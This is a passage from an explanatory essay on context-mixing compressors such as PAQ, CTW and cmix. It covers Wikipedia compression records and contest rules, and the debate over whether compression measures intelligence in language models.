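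The guarantee is weak on large files. For a one-gigabyte file (8 billion bits), with 16 models and an ε of 1/4096, it allows about 26 MB of excess even against one fixed model, compared with 4 bits for the Bayesian mixture. In Mattern's experiments on artificial sequences of up to 5,000 bits, the worst excess was roughly a tenth of the bound. The theorem does not cover PAQ because PAQ's weights are unrestricted. PAQ also typically uses a fixed learning rate, and with a fixed rate the bound grows in proportion to the file's length even for Mattern's restricted mixer.

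Joel Veness and colleagues generalised PAQ's layers of mixers in *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* (2017). Each unit works like one of PAQ's mixers, with the input as the context that selects its weights. They proved that a large enough network can learn essentially any bounded function of its input, and the proof covers the learning procedure as well as the architecture. The proof assumes bounded weights, probabilities kept away from 0 and 1, contexts that divide the input finely enough, and examples drawn independently from one distribution. The bits of a file are not independent, so the theorem doesn't imply that PAQ will find whatever pattern a file contains.

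### Short programs that PAQ misses

The digits of π show what PAQ loses by leaving out general programs. Hutter's example is the first thousand digits after the decimal point, which look random, but anyone who recognises them can compress them and predict the next one. A program of a few hundred bytes can print a million digits. PAQ learns that the file contains only ten characters, but its contexts don't help to predict which one comes next. It needs about log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits per digit, or roughly 415,000 bytes for the million. PAQ can't construct a model that computes π, though a programmer could add one.

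Mahoney gives the example of a billion zero bytes encrypted with AES-256 under the key "foobar". A short program can generate the file, but it looks random to anyone without the key, and PAQ can't make it smaller. Compressing it would require guessing the key or breaking the cipher, so this failure is little evidence of a flaw specific to PAQ. PAQ's failure on π is more informative because the digits are easy to calculate and PAQ has no model that calculates them.

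### Context tree weighting

Context tree weighting (CTW), which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, is closer to Solomonoff's mixture in form. A context tree specifies how many recent bits matter in each situation. It might use one bit of context if the last bit was 1 and two if it was 0. With a maximum depth of five bits there are 458,330 such trees, and CTW computes an exact Bayesian mixture of all of them. For each context it calculates

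P = ½ P_here + ½ P_0 P_1

where P_here is the probability that a simple counter gives to all the bits seen in that context, and P_0 and P_1 are the results for the two contexts that are one bit longer. At the maximum depth, P is just P_here. Each new bit affects only one path through the tree, so a depth of 48 bits needs 49 updates. The halves give larger trees less weight, much as Solomonoff does with longer programs.

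Veness, Hutter and colleagues used CTW as the predictor in their agent MC-AIXI (*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, 2011), which plans by simulating possible futures with the learned model. Without being told the rules, it learned to play simple games, including tic-tac-toe, a small form of poker and a version of Pac-Man with a limited view. CTW mixes over context trees instead of all programs, so this agent can't discover arbitrary programs either.

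PAQ's approach did much better than CTW on enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 English Wikipedia dump. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* lists a CTW program at 212.0 MB with 144 MB of memory, and uda, a PAQ8H variant tuned for speed, at 166.3 MB with 180 MB. Memory use is similar, but this isn't a controlled test of mixing because the programs differ in other ways. The CTW program dates from 2002, uses contexts of at most six bytes and limits its tree to 16 million nodes, while uda dates from 2006 and inherits PAQ8H's larger collection of models.

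Mattern ran a better test on the Calgary files, changing only the mixing rule and keeping the same contexts and counters. Geometric mixing produced output about 2 to 3% smaller on average than Bayesian mixing did. When Mattern joined the 14 files into one, so that the type of data changed abruptly, the gain was about 4 to 6% with contexts of four bytes or more. The mixing rule therefore probably explains only a small part of uda's 22% advantage. CTW still has the stronger theoretical guarantee against any single fixed tree. Mattern's combination of context trees with PAQ-style counters and mixing has a weaker guarantee, but one that also covers competitors that change trees partway through a file.

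### Other uses and a newer route

Knoll and de Freitas used PAQ8 to predict text as a person types, play games, classify data and compress images with some loss of detail. To classify a document, their program trains a copy of PAQ8 on each category and measures the document's code length under each copy. If the document takes 1.9 bits per character under the copy trained on sport and 2.1 under the copy trained on politics, the program chooses sport. This method outperformed earlier classifiers based on the compressors RAR and ZIP on a text task, and came close to the best results of the time in recognising shapes.

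Compressed sizes can also be used in place of Kolmogorov complexity to measure how similar two files are, but only for similarities the compressor can detect. For example, a long text and its encrypted copy are very close in Kolmogorov's sense, since a short program and a key turn one into the other, but PAQ would detect almost no similarity between them.

A newer approach trains a neural network to imitate Solomonoff's mixture. Grau-Moya and colleagues, in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), generated random programs, ran them for a limited time and trained networks to predict their output. Shorter programs appear more often in such a sample, so training a network to minimise its average code length moves it towards a time-limited version of Solomonoff's predictor. Larger networks did better, and some of what they learned transferred to other kinds of sequences. Most of the computation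 happens before compression begins, whereas PAQ starts with empty tables. Peter Bloem, in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), extended the method to real data and found that networks pre-trained on random computations learned faster and generalised better.

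## Wikipedia compression records and what they measure

Since 2006, two contests have tested compressors on the same snapshot of English Wikipedia. Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark ranks programs on enwik9, offers no prize and allows almost any hardware. The Hutter Prize pays for new records under tight limits. It used enwik8, the first tenth of enwik9, until 2020, when it switched to the full file.

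### Why the program counts

Under the Hutter Prize rules, an entrant submits a compressor that turns enwik9 into a self-extracting archive. The score is the combined size of the compressor and the archive. Each program may use up to 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk, but no GPU, and must finish in about 50 hours on one core of the test machines. An entry must improve the record by at least 1%. The award is €500,000 × (L − S)/L, where L is the old record and S is the new total.

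The benchmark adds the size of the decompressor to the size of the archive. Otherwise, an entrant could write a 1 GB decompressor that contains enwik9 and submit an empty archive. Adding a dictionary or a grammar rule therefore improves the score only if it takes more bytes off the archive than it adds to the program. The prize also counts the compressor, because Hutter wanted to discourage large handmade word tables. The total for the 2024 winner, fx2-cmix, is therefore 110,351,665 bytes in the benchmark and 110,793,128 in the prize.

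### The records

The sizes below come from the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. The first program for each file set the baseline and won no money.

| File | Date | Program | Author | Total bytes | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8 | March 2006 | paq8f | Mahoney | 18,324,887 | 1.466 |
| enwik8 | September 2006 | paq8hp5 | Ratushnyak | 17,073,018 | 1.366 |
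| enwik8 | May 2007 | paq8hp12 | Ratushnyak | 16,481,655 | 1.319 |
| enwik8 | May 2009 | decomp8 | Ratushnyak | 15,949,688 | 1.276 |
| enwik8 | November 2017 | phda9 | Ratushnyak | 15,284,944 | 1.223 |
| enwik9 | July 2019 | phda9 1.8 | Ratushnyak | 116,673,681 | 0.933 |
| enwik9 | May 2021 | starlit | Margaritov | 115,352,938 | 0.923 |
| enwik9 | July 2023 | fast-cmix | Kumar | 114,156,155 | 0.913 |
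| enwik9 | February 2024 | fx-cmix | Orav | 112,578,322 | 0.901 |
| enwik9 | September 2024 | fx2-cmix | Orav and Knoll | 110,793,128 | 0.886 |

The enwik8 record fell by 16.6% in eleven and a half years, and the enwik9 record by 5.0% in five. The later figures are within Shannon's range for English, but Shannon estimated that range for plain text, and about a quarter of enwik9 is markup, tables and links.

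At least two more programs followed in 2026: Ibrahim Marcouch's cmix-lex, which is built on fx2-cmix, and cmix-obias, a fork of cmix-lex. The main change in cmix-obias is faster code, which leaves time to run a larger neural network. Neither program is on the prize's list of winners, which still has fx2-cmix as the record holder.

By March 2026, the record on Mahoney's benchmark had fallen further, to 107.26 MB, set by nncp, with cmix second at 108.24 MB and fx2-cmix third. Fabrice Bellard's nncp is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and took 67 hours on a consumer GPU. Byron Knoll's cmix, a very large context mixer descended from PAQ8, took a week on an ordinary processor and used 31 GB of memory.

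*Tufazip* (He, 2026) describes a Transformer that took second place on 7 September with 105,388,353 bytes, the best result for an entry whose only predictor was a neural network. It takes about a week to compress the text and another to decompress it on two Nvidia B200 data-centre GPUs. On 21 November, *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reported that a dozen hybrid compressors, which don't rely on a neural network alone, could beat that score. So mixing different kinds of predictor still produces the smallest files, although neural networks now do much of the predicting.

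### Where the gains came from

A good part of the progress came from preparing the text before compressing it. Most of these programs replace common words with short codes, so a context of a few bytes covers more of the sentence. Orav's text model fxcm, a PAQ-style program that became part of fx-cmix, compresses enwik9 to about 135 MB without preparation. With a dictionary and a transform for Wikipedia's markup, it reaches about 126 MB.

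Another gain came from reordering the articles. PAQ-style models give recent evidence more weight, so an article about a French town is easier to predict right after an article about another French town. Starlit was the first prize entry to reorder articles, and cmix adopted the method in version 19, along with changes from another entry. That version reduced cmix's enwik9 total from 115.92 to 111.69 MB, or by 3.6%. The enwik8 archive shrank by only 345 bytes, presumably because the new order applied only to the full file.

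For *fx2-cmix*, Orav and Knoll used a commercial language model to help work out a new article order. The model turned each article into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its content. They reduced each list to a single number, sorted the articles by it, grouped them into clusters, and moved some types of page to the end by hand. The order counts towards the total because it has to be stored in the submitted files, but the embedding model doesn't count because neither program needs it once the order is known.

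Orav also wrote features for English and Wikipedia. *fx-cmix* has contexts for links, tables, lists, templates and quotations. Its successor reduces words to their stems and recognises articles, conjunctions and prepositions. Some of its contexts leave these words out, so in "the capital of the country" they treat "capital" as the word just before "country". Orav and Knoll credit the new word types with large improvements.

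The neural part of cmix is an LSTM, a network that processes text in sequence and keeps a memory of earlier text. When Knoll added it in version 12, the total size fell by 1.0% and compression took 51% longer. Larger networks compress far better on their own. Knoll's jax-compress, an LSTM that runs on a Google AI chip and uses the article order from fx2-cmix, reached 113.39 MB in March 2026.

### Learning or tuning

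The prize rules allow programs tuned to enwik9, even ones that fail on every other file. In the FAQ for the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, Hutter concedes that the top programs may be somewhat tuned, but says major progress won't come from coding thousands of grammatical rules by hand. He argues that a program that learns the rules from the text will do better and will also compress other texts well.

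Counting the program's size toward the total supports part of this reply. Fx2-cmix beat its predecessor by 1,785,194 bytes. Copying passages of enwik9 into the program couldn't have produced that saving, since it would only have moved bytes from one counted file to another. Orav and Knoll must have found real regularities in the file. But those regularities may be peculiar to Wikipedia, or to one dump of it. Some may also be regularities that the programmers found and the program only uses, as with the order of the articles.

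The programs learn a great deal as they read. *ts_zip*, another of Bellard's compressors, uses a language model with 169 million parameters whose weights stay fixed. It compresses enwik8 to 1.106 bits per byte and enwik9 to 1.084, so the longer file is only about 2% easier for a fixed model. Cmix falls from 1.170 to 0.864, or 26%. Article order explains a few percentage points of that drop, and most of the rest probably comes from having ten times as much text to learn from.

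In the talk *The Hutter Prize*, Alex Fraser (2026), a researcher in natural language processing, said that nobody knows whether the winners gain from syntax, from meaning or just from formatting. Fraser thinks that recent winners probably overfit enwik9, though PAQ8 itself doesn't seem to. Fraser also doubts that a deep model of meaning would save enough bits to offset its own size.

In one example, Hutter takes two sentences from an article on markup languages, blanks out twelve words and asks what a reader needs to know to restore them. Simple pattern matching recovers a few, such as "HTML" and "XML" before "documents". Another blank is the number of types of character reference, and a reader has to count the types listed after it to fill in "two". Suppose that understanding raises the probability of such a word from 1/16 to 1/2, which saves 3 bits, and that there is one such word in every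 1,000 bytes. The saving over all of enwik9 is 375,000 bytes, about 0.3% of the current record. A program could make real progress in understanding and still miss the 1% threshold, even though putting the articles in a better order is enough to clear it.

The usual check on tuning is a hidden test set. Hutter rejects this because the text may leak, and because a network trained on the whole internet may have been trained on it. His measure needs no secrecy, since any information about the file built into the program counts towards the program's size. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge*, published in June 2026, describes a contest that did use hidden tests, for general-purpose compressors with at most 8 GB of memory. The organisers concluded that hidden tests and outside data are important for judging how well a compressor generalises.

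A contest can also combine a size limit with unseen text. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a 2026 challenge that limited the weights and training code to a combined 16 MB, and training to ten minutes on eight GPUs. The score was the number of bits the model needed to encode held-out web text. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, counted 2,037 submissions to the challenge's code repository.

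Hutter is right that counting the decompressor's size prevents cheating, but it doesn't show how much of each compression gain carries over to other text. Running the record programs on a later Wikipedia dump, with their handmade lists unchanged, would measure that.

### Compression and ability in language models

The best evidence that compression correlates with ability comes from language models. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about 30 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Models that compressed external text better also scored higher. In each area, the correlation between bits per character and the average score was about −0.95, so the relationship was nearly linear.

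That is a strong result, but the sample contained only base models, which have had no further training as assistants, and the paper didn't count the models' weights in the compressed sizes. More data and computing power improve both compression and test scores, so the correlation doesn't show that better compression by itself means more ability. The correlation can also fail to hold between two versions of one model. The further training that makes a model follow instructions also made it worse at predicting people's responses in the experiments that Binz and colleagues studied.

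The relation probably doesn't extend to PAQ. In the 2023 paper *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues compressed enwik9 with DeepMind's Chinchilla models. The billion-parameter version reduced it to 11.3% of its size, or 113 MB, not counting the model's weights. Cmix reduces it to 108 MB. If the same linear relation held for both, cmix would be the more capable system, but it can't follow an instruction or answer a question.

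The two figures measure different things. Chinchilla had fixed weights and compressed the file in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training. Cmix starts with little more than a dictionary and handmade contexts, and by the last article it has learned from almost a gigabyte of the same encyclopedia. Its score therefore mostly reflects how quickly it learns the patterns in one file. Huang and colleagues compared models with fixed weights, like Chinchilla, on text chosen to be newer than their training data.

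Base language models are also poor at following instructions, so cmix's failure to do so doesn't settle the matter. A fairer test would be to run cmix on enwik9 and then measure its code length for each answer to a multiple-choice question, as researchers often do with base models. cmix would probably do badly on questions that require combining facts from different articles, because most of its contexts depend on matching recent words and characters.

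### Charging for the weights

Counting the weights toward the compressed size reverses the ranking of language models. The largest Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, compressed enwik9 to 83 MB, while gzip compressed it to 323 MB. At two bytes per parameter, though, the model itself takes 140 GB, so its total is 140 times the size of the original file.

Nacrith, a 2026 compressor that mixes a pretrained language model with context models, depends on the same exemption. It compresses *Alice in Wonderland* to 0.918 bits per byte, 44% less than cmix. The compressed book takes up about 17 KB, and the language model's weights take up about 500 MB. The language model may well have also seen *Alice* in training, since the book is widely copied.

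In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, Gwern (2026) argues that counting a model's size in its score has made the prize irrelevant to modern AI. Suppose a model is 1 TB larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text. The extra terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the model has to compress 800 TB of text before the savings offset its extra size. Enwik9 is 1/800,000 of that. Gwern writes that, by the prize's measure, a model like GPT-5 is "stupider than a cat". Gwern adds that in 20 years the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI, apart from supplying two convenient test files.

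Hutter's answer is online learning, as in PAQ. The program then needs only the code for an untrained network, which is short however many weights the network has. Nncp takes this approach with a Transformer of around 200 million parameters, and its decompressor takes up 0.63 MB. Bellard reports in *NNCP* that it compresses enwik9 to 0.853 bits per byte, slightly better than cmix.

Counting the decompressor's size rules out pretrained weights but not large networks. The Hutter Prize's hardware rules exclude nncp. Hutter defends these rules by arguing that the contest should reward ideas rather than the largest budget, and that allowing GPUs would favour methods that suit GPUs.

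Tufazip starts with a 34-million-parameter model trained in advance and shrunk to 4.33 MB, about one bit per parameter. The model's two trained layers initialize all twelve layers of the final 163-million-parameter network, which keeps learning as it compresses. Gwern calculates that the stored model must save 0.035 bits per byte on enwik9 to offset its own size. Even cmix-obias, which was built for the prize, includes 23,002 bytes of pretrained weights.

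Gwern's objection to the file's size is stronger. Online learning removes the need to store weights, but a network can't learn from a gigabyte of Wikipedia what current models learn from thousands of times as much text. Hutter partly accepts this. He writes in the Hutter Prize answers that if programs prove unable to extract enough background knowledge from enwik9, the file isn't a representative sample of human knowledge and the contest should use a larger one.

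Gwern would replace the rule that counts a program's size against it with a test of predicting later Wikipedia edits. Entrants would submit a system of any size, and the organisers would run it on fixed hardware. No system could have the answers stored, because the edits would be made after it was submitted. Each entrant would also receive the current champion's predictions and score only for improving on them, much as a PAQ mixer gains only from a model that adds something to the others. This would let pretrained models compete, but the test text would change every round, so nobody could compare scores across decades as they can with enwik9.
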